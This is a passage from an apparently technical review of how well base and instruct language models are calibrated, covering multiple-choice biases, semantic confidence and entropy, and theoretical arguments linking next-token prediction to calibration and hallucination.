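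The trend is clearer among smaller and older models. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested Pythia, a family of eight base models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. All eight scored barely above chance on MMLU, but ECE fell steadily with size. ECE also fell as the 1.4-billion-parameter model trained, apart from a rise at the last checkpoint, while its accuracy hardly changed. Some models in the LLaMA family did not follow the size trend.

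Zhu and colleagues suggest that larger Pythia models are more aware of their own limits, but the results could also mean that larger models are just less arbitrarily biased towards one option. A model that guesses among four options has an ECE of zero if it gives each a probability of 0.25, even if it cannot identify which questions are hard. The larger models' confidence did fall into a lower and narrower range, as both explanations predict. Evidence that a model can distinguish hard questions from easy ones has to come from models that answer a good share of the questions correctly.

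*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 base models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, along with their instruct versions. On about 420 general-knowledge questions, every model had an ECE of about 0.1 or less on at least one uncertainty measure. This standard is lenient because the researchers tried more than a dozen measures per model, and some will do well by luck. Calibration was weaker on MMLU and on a set of reading-comprehension questions. The broad pattern of 2022 thus still holds in current open models, with exceptions, but most of the benefit of size seems to come before a model reaches a few billion parameters.

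### When paraphrases compete

BIG-Bench's default format also lists the options, but without letters, and the model has to write out the full text of its choice. Kadavath and colleagues found poorer calibration in this format. Both formats show the options, so the difference must come from how the model gives its answer. They expected even worse calibration with no options listed, because nothing would then favor the test's wording over any other.

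*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) describes how a correct option can get a low probability because the model puts much of the probability on other wordings of the same answer. In one example, the question is what a human who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. If the prompt leaves out the options, much of the model's probability goes to "bathtub", which is a good answer but not on the list. "Whirlpool bath" expresses nearly the same idea in rarer words and gets little probability, so "puddle" can score highest of the four. In another example, GPT-3 correctly ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" first when "USA" is replaced with "U.S. of A."

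Their remedy is to divide out how likely the wording is in general:

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid \text{question})}{P(y \mid \text{lead-in alone})}$$

For CommonsenseQA the lead-in is "? the answer is:". In an invented example, "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.001 after the question and 0.00001 after the lead-in, while "puddle" has 0.002 and 0.0002. The raw probabilities favour "puddle", but "whirlpool bath" has the higher score, 100 against 10. With the largest GPT-3 model, the correction raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 61% to 67% and on the science questions of OpenBookQA from 33% to 58%, but lowered it from 74% to 63% on an easy set of school science questions. A more basic drawback for calibration is that the scores are not probabilities, so the method can improve the choice of answer without giving any confidence in it.

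*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that the competition can't change the chosen answer if the total probability of all unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the top two options. Suppose three options have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10, which leaves 0.10 for everything else. Even if all of that belonged to paraphrases of the second option, its total would be only 0.40, so the first option would still be chosen. But the first option's probability could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.60, depending on how much of the remaining 0.10 belongs to its own paraphrases. The usual practice of rescaling the listed options to add up to 1 gives 0.56 regardless.

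Jiang and colleagues met the same problem even though their prompts showed the options, because they scored the answer's text. In one question, the model gave the right answer, "devoted", a probability of 0.04. When they replaced it with "dedicated", the probability rose to 0.94. To recover the lost probability, they paraphrased each option by translating it into German and back, then added up the probabilities. On the harder collection, this lowered the ECE of a version of UnifiedQA from 0.144 to 0.122. A few machine-made paraphrases can't cover every wording the model might have used, so the true effect of wording may well be larger.

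Using letters as answers removes nearly all of this competition, but the same letter can still be written in several ways, so Moore and colleagues add up the probabilities of "A", "A.", "A)", "a" and similar tokens before they compare the options.

### When letters carry a bias

A model may prefer some answer letters regardless of the options' content. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, found such preferences in 20 models on three benchmarks, and reordering the options changed the models' answers. They traced the effect mainly to the label tokens. Even before the options' content has any influence, the model gives more probability to some letters than others, for example to "A" than to "C".

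This distorts confidence. For example, suppose the content of four options deserves probabilities of 0.25, 0.50, 0.125 and 0.125, but the model's built-in preferences for A, B, C and D are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. If the two multiply, the rescaled probabilities are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, so B, the clear favourite on content, only ties with A. On a test where each letter is right equally often, such a model would tend to be overconfident in A and underconfident in the other letters. A calibration curve that pools all the letters could hide much of this miscalibration.

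The same arithmetic gives a correction. Zheng and colleagues shuffle the options on a small number of questions, so that each answer appears under different letters, and estimate the model's preference for each letter. They then remove the estimated preference from the model's probabilities on the remaining questions. The procedure needs no answer key, but it assumes that the preference is much the same from question to question. Someone who doubts this can average over several option orders for every question, which takes more computation.

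### Judging one answer at a time

On a multiple-choice question with lettered options, a model divides its probability among a few answers, one of which is right. It can do this just by comparing them. Kadavath and colleagues tested in two ways whether the models could also judge a single answer.

In the first, they paired each BIG-Bench question once with the right answer and once with a randomly chosen wrong option, and measured P(True) for each pair. The 52-billion-parameter model was quite well calibrated but overconfident near 0 and 1. Results on MMLU were similar. Judging answers that the model itself has written is harder than judging these, which came from the benchmarks.

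Half the proposed answers in this test were right, and the measured calibration depends on that proportion. Suppose that among answers with a P(True) of 0.8, four are right for every wrong one. If the test included all three wrong options for each question instead of one, there would be three wrong answers at that score for every four right ones, and accuracy would be only 57%.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran a test of this second kind, in which recent base models judged each of the four MMLU options separately. ECE varied far more across models than it did with lettered options. It rose from 0.066 to 0.191 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.040 to 0.133 for Qwen3 30B, but fell from 0.057 to 0.027 for Llama 3.1 70B. Gemma 3 4B had the lowest ECE, 0.021, but its Brier score was 0.188, the same as if it had given every option a probability of 0.25. It was calibrated because it hardly distinguished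 right options from wrong ones. Llama 3.1 70B had a similar ECE but a Brier score of 0.099, so it could distinguish many of them.

In their other test, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of each question with "none of the above". In MMLU this was option D, so the new option was correct wherever D had been. Accuracy fell sharply, and the probabilities for D became much less reliable. Even the largest model chose "none of the above" too rarely, including when it was shown 20 solved examples. The change may have made a few questions ambiguous, but the researchers thought it made sense for the vast majority of MMLU.

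The result suggests that comparing visible options is easier than judging one of them on its own. For example, a model might be asked who was the first US president, with the options Barack Obama, Michael Jackson and "none of the above". Obama is the better of the two names because he was a president, but to choose "none of the above", the model must judge that both names are wrong. Each judgement adds a chance of error, so a model that correctly rejects a wrong answer 90% of the time would reject three wrong answers only 73% of the time, if its errors were independent. High confidence in a lettered answer may therefore mean only that the other options looked worse.

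The largest model did well on the True/False questions, so an inability to judge single answers is probably not the whole explanation. The model may also have been biased against the phrase "none of the above", much like the bias against certain letters. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

Later models still have trouble with "none of the above". *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) fine-tuned a model to handle this option, but it was only 57.7% accurate on such questions, well below its accuracy on ordinary ones. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested three systems built to choose from lists, including GPT-6 Luna Decisions. None of the three is a base model. When the researchers removed every correct choice from questions about cases at the European Court of Human Rights, the systems' mean confidence in their picks was still 0.83 to 0.87. When "none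 of the above" was on the list, they chose it for only 7% to 37% of these questions. They chose it 93% to 100% of the time when the researchers filled the lists with random choices from elsewhere in a dataset.

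## Pre-trained models on questions answered in free text

Most questions people ask a language model don't come with lettered options. Asked for the capital of France, a model may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", and its probability is split across all the possible wordings. The probability of a single token doesn't help much. In the longest answer, the first token, "The", could begin almost any reply. The probability of "Paris" may be near 1, but it depends on the five words before it and is different in "It's Paris".

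Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple found that base models are usually calibrated when different wordings of the same answer count as one answer, as long as the models answer directly instead of reasoning first.

### From wordings to meanings

Their method uses a function $B$ that takes a question $x$ and an answer text $z$ and returns a class. All three Paris answers belong to one class, and "Rome" belongs to another. The model's probability for class $k$ is the total probability of the texts in it:

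$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z:\,B(x,z)=k} P(z \mid x)$$

The researchers estimate these sums from samples. Here is an invented result for 50 samples.

| Answer | Samples | Class |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 20 | Paris |
| "It's Paris" | 12 | Paris |
| "The capital of France is Paris" | 8 | Paris |
| "Rome" | 6 | Rome |
| "It's Berlin" | 4 | Berlin |

The most common wording has a share of only 0.40, but the most common class contains 40 of the 50 samples, so the semantic confidence is 0.80. That class matches the reference answer, so the semantic accuracy on this question is 1. It would be 0 if Rome had been the most common class. The researchers repeat this over thousands of questions. The model is semantically calibrated if the most common class is correct for about 80% of the questions with a semantic confidence near 0.80, and likewise at every other confidence level.

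Semantic confidence applies to the most common answer, which a user who asks only once may not get. If a perfectly calibrated model has a semantic confidence of 0.70 on each of 100 questions, the most common meaning is right on 70 of them. One random reply to each question would be right only 49 to 58 times on average. An average of 49 correct replies would come from those 70 questions, and at most 9 from the other 30, where the right answer makes up at most 30% of the replies.

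Small samples also inflate the share of the most common meaning. If a model spreads its probability evenly over ten meanings, each has a true probability of 0.10, but the one sampled most often will make up about 27% of 10 samples on average, or 17% of 50. This may partly explain why calibration improved with the number of samples in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026), which drew between 5 and 25 samples per question from an instruct version of Llama. The gains faded beyond about ten samples.

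### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, had already grouped answers by meaning, but they computed a different quantity from the groups:

$$H = -\sum_k \pi_x(k)\,\ln \pi_x(k)$$

Semantic entropy is zero when every sample has the same meaning and rises as the meanings become more varied. In the Paris example it is 0.64, whereas treating each wording as a separate answer would give 1.46.

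Semantic confidence depends only on the largest share, while entropy depends on all of them. If one meaning has a share of 0.6 and another has 0.4, the entropy is 0.67. If four meanings split the 0.4 equally, the entropy is 1.23. Semantic confidence is 0.6 in both cases. Because entropy is not a probability, researchers can test how well it ranks answers, but they must convert it into a probability before they can test its calibration.

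Farquhar and colleagues drew ten answers per question and grouped those that implied each other. Over 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning and 0.698 for P(True). Every model was a chat or instruct model, so the result is good evidence of discrimination in post-trained models but does not show whether base models are calibrated.

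Semantic entropy is meant to detect errors that vary from run to run. In one example, a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes names the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. If a model repeats the same misconception in every sample, its semantic entropy is 0 and its semantic confidence is 1, so neither measure detects the error.

### The experiments on base and instruct models

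Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on four question sets. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and OpenMathInstruct-2 consists mostly of competition-level mathematics. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and SimpleQA has factual questions that its makers selected to be hard for OpenAI's models. The models had between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters and came mainly from the Qwen, Mistral, Llama and Gemma families. (The paper's main text names "Gemini", but its list of models contains only Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, Google's open models.)

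Each prompt began with five solved examples from the same dataset, written in the style the researchers wanted: a word or short phrase, a full sentence, or, for the mathematics datasets only, chain-of-thought followed by an answer. They used up to 10,000 questions from each dataset and sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1.

To group the answers, the researchers first extracted the final answer from each response, using a simple program for concise and chain-of-thought responses and Qwen3-14B, an instruct model, for full sentences. On the two factual sets, Qwen3-14B then judged which extracted answers meant the same thing. The researchers measured calibration with SmoothECE, but fixed the width of its bell curve at 0.05 to make the results easier to compare with ordinary binned ECE.

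| Version and answer style | Mathematics | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Base, concise | Calibrated | Calibrated |
| Base, full sentence | Calibrated | Calibrated |
| Base, chain-of-thought | Underconfident | Not tested |
| Instruct, concise or full sentence | Often miscalibrated, typically overconfident | Mostly overconfident |
| Instruct, chain-of-thought | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 | Not tested |

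Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly. On OpenMathInstruct-2, for example, the Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters had calibration errors between 0.017 and 0.031. The models were about as well calibrated with full-sentence answers as with concise ones, even though the researchers had varied the sentence structure of the examples so that the models would word the same answer in many ways. This result is hard to explain if the models are calibrated only on particular strings.

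Size made little difference to calibration. The researchers used accuracy as a stand-in for scale and found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error in base models that answered directly. Even models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated, with a few exceptions, such as the smallest Qwen2.5 model when it answered GSM8K in full sentences. As with the Pythia models' guesses on MMLU, good calibration doesn't show that a small model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

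Many of the instruct models were miscalibrated, usually because their samples agreed more often than they were right. The size of the error varied widely, even within one model. The instruct version of Qwen3-14B had errors of 0.15, 0.50 and 0.95 on OpenMathInstruct-2 across the three answer styles. The error of 0.95 probably reflects more than ordinary overconfidence, because a model would have to give the same answer to a problem almost every time and be right on at most about 5% of the problems. Formatting may have contributed, because Qwen models often wrote out their reasoning when the prompt asked for a single word, and the researchers discarded concise mathematics responses longer than 15 characters.

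Lamb and colleagues tested three of the same instruct models and also found poor calibration on TriviaQA and on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. The models were well calibrated on SQuAD, where the prompt includes a passage that contains the answer, but their uncertainty was still not useful for predicting errors there. For example, the Qwen model's semantic entropy at temperature 1 predicted errors with an AUROC of about 0.57 on SQuAD, little better than chance, compared with 0.77 on TriviaQA.

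Comparing a base model with a finished instruct model can't show which stage of post-training harmed calibration, so Nakkiran and colleagues compared three models from one line: Mistral-7B, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and a version that also had direct preference optimization (DPO). The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This suggests that preference training caused the miscalibration, though the evidence comes from a single model and recipe. In the abstract of the paper's November 2025 version, Nakkiran and colleagues write that "RL instruction-tuning" breaks calibration. In the version for the ICLR 2026 conference, they write "instruction-tuning procedures" instead, which fits this comparison better because it tested DPO.

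### Weak pluralities in chain-of-thought

The base models' calibration got worse when they reasoned before answering. On OpenMathInstruct-2, the same three Qwen3 base models had calibration errors between 0.20 and 0.23, roughly ten times as large as before. These models were calibrated on the same problems when they answered immediately, so mathematics itself was not the cause.

The base models were underconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues explain that on GSM8K the most common answer was almost always right but often came from only a weak plurality of the samples. Suppose that on each of 100 word problems, 35 of the 50 samples reach the most common answer, while the other 15 contain various slips and end with different numbers. The semantic confidence is 0.70 on every problem. If the most common answer is right on 98 of them, the semantic accuracy is 0.98, and the model is underconfident by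 0.28.

A single chain of reasoning from this model would be right about 69% of the time, so 0.70 is a good estimate for one reply but far too low for the answer that wins the vote. Arithmetic slips differ from run to run and rarely lead to the same wrong number, so voting removes most of them. When a calibrated model answers directly and its most common answer also has a share of 0.70, that answer is wrong on 30 of 100 questions, and on those 30 most of the samples give the same wrong answer. The researchers' theory predicts calibration only for direct answers, because a model usually can't determine the result of a long calculation before it starts writing.

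*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. It found that agreement among ten samples was well calibrated in instruct and reasoning models that wrote long answers to science and mathematics questions. The conflict comes partly from the measure. On multiple-choice sets, the models judged each option separately as correct or incorrect, and confidence was the share of samples that gave the same verdict. With four options, a model that rejected every option would be right 75% of the time, which leaves much less room for weak-plurality errors.

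Their arithmetic sets include GSM8K, where they grouped the final numbers, which is closer to the method of Nakkiran and colleagues. But one of their main summaries is the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which would be perfect even for a model that was underconfident by exactly 0.2 at every level. Müller and colleagues also plot calibration curves and report ECE, so this doesn't refute their finding, and the two papers' results may conflict for some instruct models. They left base models out of the test because these could not follow the long-form task well enough, so their results don't challenge the finding that base models are underconfident with chain-of-thought.

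### Asking the same question in different words

Grouping answers by meaning accounts for variation in how a model phrases its answers, but the wording of the question can also change the answers. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?", which could also be worded "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" If a model's samples agree under one wording but change under the other, their agreement is a poor measure of the model's uncertainty.

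Researchers tested the base and chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. For every question they drew 12 answers, either all from one wording or two from each of six paraphrases. They measured how widely the answers spread in meaning and used that spread to predict errors.

| Model | Questions | AUROC, one wording | AUROC, six wordings |
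|---|---|---|---|
| Base | TriviaQA | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Chat | TriviaQA | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Base | Natural Questions | 0.778 | 0.779 |
| Chat | Natural Questions | 0.681 | 0.731 |

Paraphrasing hardly helped the base model, and its small gain on TriviaQA was within the variation between repeated runs. The chat model gained four to five points on both sets but remained behind the base model. Sampling from one wording apparently revealed most of the base model's uncertainty, whereas the chat model's samples agreed partly because they all came from the same prompt.

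The base model was still sensitive to wording. With six samples from each of two paraphrases, the difference between the paraphrases accounted for 34% of the spread in its TriviaQA answers, compared with 38% for the chat model. A model that ignored wording would show about 17% by chance. On Natural Questions the gap between the two models was wider, with 26% for the base model and 32% for the chat model.

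Cox and colleagues describe their results as calibration, but they report AUROC, which measures only discrimination. They also sampled the Llama models at a temperature of 0.6, which makes the answers agree more than the models' own probabilities imply. Their results support the claim that a base model's uncertainty is more informative than a chat model's.

### How grouping and prompts affect the results

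The accuracy of semantic confidence depends on how well the sampled answers are grouped by meaning. Farquhar and colleagues describe a failure on a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. The model answered "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others, and the method treated these as different meanings and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable. If 30 of 50 samples gave the full date and 20 gave only the year, the semantic confidence would be 0.6 with the two answers grouped separately and 1.0 with them grouped together. There may be no correct grouping, because "1998" is compatible with two different dates in that year that are not compatible with each other.

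In the experiments of Nakkiran and colleagues, the grouping also determines whether the most common answer matches the reference, so one bad judgement can change both confidence and accuracy. The base models were also calibrated on concise answers to mathematics problems, which a program grouped without using another model. Qwen3-14B's judgements therefore can't have produced the overall result, although they may have shifted the numbers for trivia.

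The five solved examples also matter because, without them, a base model might continue with another question or a paragraph of commentary, and it would be unclear what to group. The evidence for semantic calibration thus comes from base models prompted to answer in a set format.

The experiments also score only the most common meaning, so they test confidence calibration. Full calibration would also cover Rome's share of 0.12 in the Paris example. Nakkiran and colleagues consider full calibration too demanding to hold in general. It is impractical even to measure when there are very many possible answers.

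All four datasets consist mostly of questions on which a model's errors have no common source. Nakkiran and colleagues expect that TruthfulQA, which covers popular misconceptions, could be an exception, but they did not test it. Kadavath and colleagues got good results on TruthfulQA, but they included the true answer among the options given to their models, so those results don't show whether it is an exception.

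## Why predicting the next token should produce calibration

Pre-training scores a base model on the exact token that comes next, and never on whether the share of its samples that give an answer matches how often that answer is right. Nakkiran and colleagues explain why base models that answer directly should be calibrated anyway. Their argument rests on four premises, two of which have full proofs:

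1. Cross-entropy loss is a proper scoring rule, so the true probabilities have the lowest expected loss. (Proved)
2. A model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment based only on its confidence would lower its loss. (Proved)
3. Pre-training leaves no easily learned improvement unused. (Conjectured)
4. The adjustment is easy to learn if the network can predict the distribution of its own answers before it writes one. (Partly proved)

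### Miscalibration raises the loss

Minimizing a proper loss does not guarantee calibration. A model that learned the true probabilities would be calibrated, but no real model does, and the model with the lowest loss in a restricted class can be badly miscalibrated. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows this with logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to yes-or-no data. In its example, the outcome is always "no" when a variable $x$ is below −1, always "yes" when it is above 1, and equally likely to be either in between. The curve with the lowest loss gives "yes" a probability of about 0.8 just below $x = 1$, where the true frequency is 0.5.

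A function that mapped this 0.8 to 0.5 would lower the loss, but logistic regression can't represent it. Błasiok and colleagues prove that a predictor is calibrated exactly when no function applied to its output lowers its expected loss.

Nakkiran and colleagues extend the result to language models in their Theorem 7, which holds for any way of sorting strings into classes, including by meaning. The adjustment uses a number $\tau$ between −1 and 1 for each level of semantic confidence. It multiplies the probability of every string in the model's most likely class by $e^{\tau}$, then rescales the probabilities of all strings to sum to 1. A model is calibrated for its most likely class exactly when no choice of $\tau$ values lowers its expected loss.

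Suppose a model has a semantic confidence of 0.7 on a group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Multiplying the top class by 0.643 (a $\tau$ of −0.44) lowers its probability to 0.6. The wordings within a class keep their relative probabilities, so only the class totals affect the change in loss. On the 60% of questions where the top answer is right, the loss rises by $\ln(0.7/0.6)$, or 0.154 nats, the unit of loss with natural logarithms. On the other 40%, the probability left for other answers rises from 0.3 to 0.4, and the loss falls by $\ln(0.4/0.3)$, or 0.288 nats. The average saving per question is

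$$0.4 \times 0.288 - 0.6 \times 0.154 \approx 0.023 \text{ nats}$$

The proof of the theorem uses the slope of the average loss on these questions at $\tau = 0$, which equals confidence minus accuracy, here 0.1. If confidence and accuracy differ, a small change in $\tau$ in the right direction lowers the loss. If they are equal, the slope is zero, and because the loss is convex in $\tau$, it is already at its minimum.

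Small calibration errors raise the loss very little. A model with a confidence of 0.61 and an accuracy of 0.60 could lower its loss by only 0.0002 nats by correcting the error. An error ten times as large would allow a reduction about a hundred times as large, or roughly 0.02 nats. For yes-or-no predictions, Błasiok and colleagues prove that if a smoothed measure of calibration error equals $E$, some smooth adjustment to the predictions lowers the loss by at least $2E^2$ nats. When $E$ is 0.1, the loss can therefore be lowered by at least 0.02 nats, close to the figure in the example. Training that finds all but the smallest reductions will leave a model nearly calibrated, but it may not remove the last percentage point of error, because doing so barely lowers the loss.

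### Whether training finds the easy gains

Theorem 7 describes a model whose loss no such adjustment can lower, but it does not show that training produces one. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pre-training has already made any loss-lowering adjustment that a network could learn through light fine-tuning. This is much weaker than assuming that training finds the best possible network.

Błasiok and colleagues give several reasons to believe something similar. A few extra layers are enough to rescale a network's output, so developers would probably have added them if that lowered the loss noticeably. Gradient descent, the usual training method, might also find such a simple change without extra layers, though Błasiok and colleagues call this idea "informal and speculative". They prove a result for an idealized method that chooses the network with the lowest sum of squared loss and a complexity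 penalty. If adding a rescaling raises the penalty by at most $\lambda$, then no rescaling of the chosen network can lower its squared loss by more than $\lambda$.

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) also gives a partial proof for text, using recurrent neural networks, which read text one token at a time and keep a working memory. A distinguisher is a small network used to tell a model's next $k$ tokens from real text. If a distinguisher succeeds with an advantage of $a$, making the outputs it flags less likely lowers the model's loss per token by at least $a^2/4k$. A slightly larger model could build in this correction. So if no slightly larger model lowers the loss per token by $\varepsilon^2/4k$ or more, no small distinguisher has an advantage above $\varepsilon$ against the original model.

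Miscalibration is a difference of this kind. In the example above, the model's top answer would appear in 70% of its own continuations and 60% of the real ones. But a distinguisher could use this difference only if a small network could compute the model's top answer. The proof also assumes that training reaches the minimum loss for each network size, which gradient descent does not guarantee.

The same reasoning may explain why the image classifiers that Guo and colleagues tested in 2017 were poorly calibrated even though they were trained with a proper loss. Calibration depends on the loss on new data. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that developers of classifiers care about the error rate and often keep training while the loss on held-out data rises. Developers of language models monitor the held-out loss and stop training before it rises.

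### When the adjustment is easy to learn

A language model can't directly lower the probability of a whole class of answers, because it produces one token at a time. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and gives "Canberra", in all its wordings, a probability of 0.7. To lower this to 0.6, the model must start by changing the probabilities of its first token, and a first token such as "The" could begin an answer that names any city.

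Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the model can make the adjustment by multiplying each token's probability by

$$1 + (e^{\tau} - 1)\,g$$

and then rescaling. Here $g$ is the probability that the answer will end up in the top class if this token comes next. The table works this through with invented numbers.

| First token | Original probability | Chance the answer will be Canberra ($g$) | Multiplier | New probability |
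|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.400 | 1.0 | 0.643 | 0.343 |
| "The" | 0.500 | 0.6 | 0.786 | 0.524 |
| "Sydney" | 0.100 | 0.0 | 1.000 | 0.133 |

If the model begins with "The", the same formula adjusts the tokens that follow, and the total probability of Canberra comes to exactly 0.6.

The formula uses only the model's initial confidence, the original token probabilities and $g$. A network that already computes these numbers could therefore make the adjustment with a small additional circuit. This proves that a network can represent the adjustment, but training may not find it. The network must also be able to compute $g$, which seems likely for a short factual answer but unlikely before a long calculation. Nakkiran and colleagues use this difficulty to explain why base models that reason before answering are poorly calibrated.

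For a related reason, the theory covers only the model's top answer. Full calibration would require adjustments that depend on the model's whole distribution over answers, and Nakkiran and colleagues think there are too many such adjustments for a model to learn from a realistic amount of data.

### Testing the argument with small adapters

If the argument is right, a model should be better calibrated on questions where it can easily learn to predict its own answers. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on the GSM8K word problems with five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, and three answer styles. They sampled 50 responses to each question and kept only the final answers. They then trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to the original network, for each of the 15 combinations of model and style to produce these answers directly from the question.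 For chain-of-thought responses, the adapter had to predict the final answer without writing out the reasoning.

The adapters learned to imitate the models' own answers, right or wrong, so they could be trained without the correct answers. On 2,000 held-out questions, the researchers measured the gap between each adapter's distribution and the model's actual distribution, and compared that gap with the model's calibration error.

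Calibration error was small where the gap was small. Both were large for the chain-of-thought combinations and for the 0.5-billion-parameter model answering in full sentences. This fits the theory, but five of the 15 combinations involve chain-of-thought, so much of the correlation may reflect other differences between reasoning and answering directly. The smallest model's full-sentence answers are stronger evidence, because they were hard to predict and poorly calibrated even without chain-of-thought. However, they are only one combination, and all the tests used one model family and one dataset. A successful adapter also shows only that a network can learn to predict its answers with a little training, not that its hidden states already contain the prediction.

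### A shorter derivation

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive a weaker form of calibration in a few lines. They divide all plausible texts into valid ones, $V$, and errors, $E$. Let $A$ be the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. Their measure of miscalibration is

$$\delta = |\hat{p}(A) - p(A)|$$

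where $\hat{p}(A)$ is the share of the model's output that falls in $A$ and $p(A)$ is the corresponding share of the training distribution. If we multiply the model's probabilities in $A$ by a factor $s$ and rescale, the slope of the cross-entropy loss at $s = 1$ has size $\delta$. So unless $\delta$ is zero, some other factor would lower the loss. If $A$ holds 70% of the model's output but 60% of the training distribution, the arithmetic is the same as in the earlier example, and the best factor is again 0.643.

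This is a much lower standard than a small ECE because it checks only one threshold. A model that gave every plausible text the same probability would have a $\delta$ of zero. The derivation also does not cover how a network that writes token by token would do the rescaling. Nakkiran and colleagues' circuit addresses that problem.

### Why a calibrated base model makes errors

Kalai and colleagues use $\delta$ to show that a calibrated base model must make some errors, even if its training text contains none. They turn the model into a classifier that labels a text valid if it belongs to $A$. The test is an equal mix of valid texts from the training distribution and errors chosen uniformly at random. If the classifier mislabels a share $m$ of them, the rate at which the model generates errors satisfies

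$$\text{error rate} \geq 2m - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The bound comes from adding up the classifier's two kinds of mistake. The first is labeling errors valid. The model gives each of these errors a probability above $1/|E|$, so it generates them at least as often as they appear among the test's errors. The second is rejecting valid texts. A calibrated model must put about as much probability outside $A$ as the training distribution does. The model gives no text outside $A$ a probability above $1/|E|$, so the valid texts there have a total probability of at most $|V|/|E|$, and the rest of the probability outside $A$ goes to errors.

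Birthdays illustrate the bound because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and a model can learn which is right only from the training text. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) had already used the Good–Turing estimate to work out how often errors on such facts should occur. Under this estimate, the share of observations seen exactly once approximates the chance that the next one will be new. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text appear only once, about 20% of future birthday statements will be new. A calibrated model gives about that much probability to statements it has not seen, and nearly all of it goes to false ones because the model can't identify the true ones.

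The 2025 paper extends this to models that answer prompts and can say "I don't know". If 20% of 100 million training examples are birthdays that appear once, its bound guarantees an error rate of at least 0.18 minus $\delta$, with 99% probability. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, ran simulations in which false statements also rose roughly in line with the share of facts seen once. When they gave extra weight to about 6% of the training examples, miscalibration increased and false statements in some cases fell by half.

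The bound applies to arbitrary facts, such as who ate a tuna sandwich last Tuesday and where. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for errors in arithmetic, which follows rules, or in the titles of publications, which usually appear many times. Their proof assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) shows that this assumption leaves almost no chance of discovering a new true statement. The paper adds a set of candidate statements that known patterns make more plausible. If each candidate has an even chance of being true, a model that draws from this set should make one discovery for every error.

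A model could avoid all errors by always writing "I don't know", but its $\delta$ would then be large because this answer is rare in the training text. Kalai and colleagues therefore consider errors inevitable only for base models. They think errors persist after post-training largely because grading rewards guesses.

Calibration can still help a user notice these errors. A model with no information about someone's birthday might give each of the 365 dates the same probability. It would be calibrated but wrong 99.7% of the time. A user who sampled repeatedly would notice the problem because the answers would rarely agree, but a user who asked once would see only a confident-looking date.

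### Calibration to text and calibration to truth

Theorem 7 counts an answer as right if it matches the answer in the text the model is predicting, even if that text is wrong. As *Innovation* (2026) points out, Kalai and Vempala's framework treats any statement that the source of documents can produce as a fact and has no separate notion of truth. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates only when it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia.

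Suppose that 80% of the texts about a goldfish's memory say it lasts three seconds, which is a myth. A model that matched these texts would give the myth a probability of 0.8. It would be calibrated to the texts, but on a test of such questions it would be 80% confident and always wrong. Kalai and colleagues list this kind of copied error separately from the errors their bound covers, which would occur even with perfect training data.

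The argument therefore predicts agreement with the facts only where the relevant text is mostly correct. That is a reasonable assumption for most trivia and school mathematics but not for the misconceptions in TruthfulQA. The prompt may also matter, because five correctly answered questions in the prompt resemble the start of a quiz with an answer key, and such documents probably contain fewer misconceptions than text in general.

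### Unfamiliar questions and hidden groups

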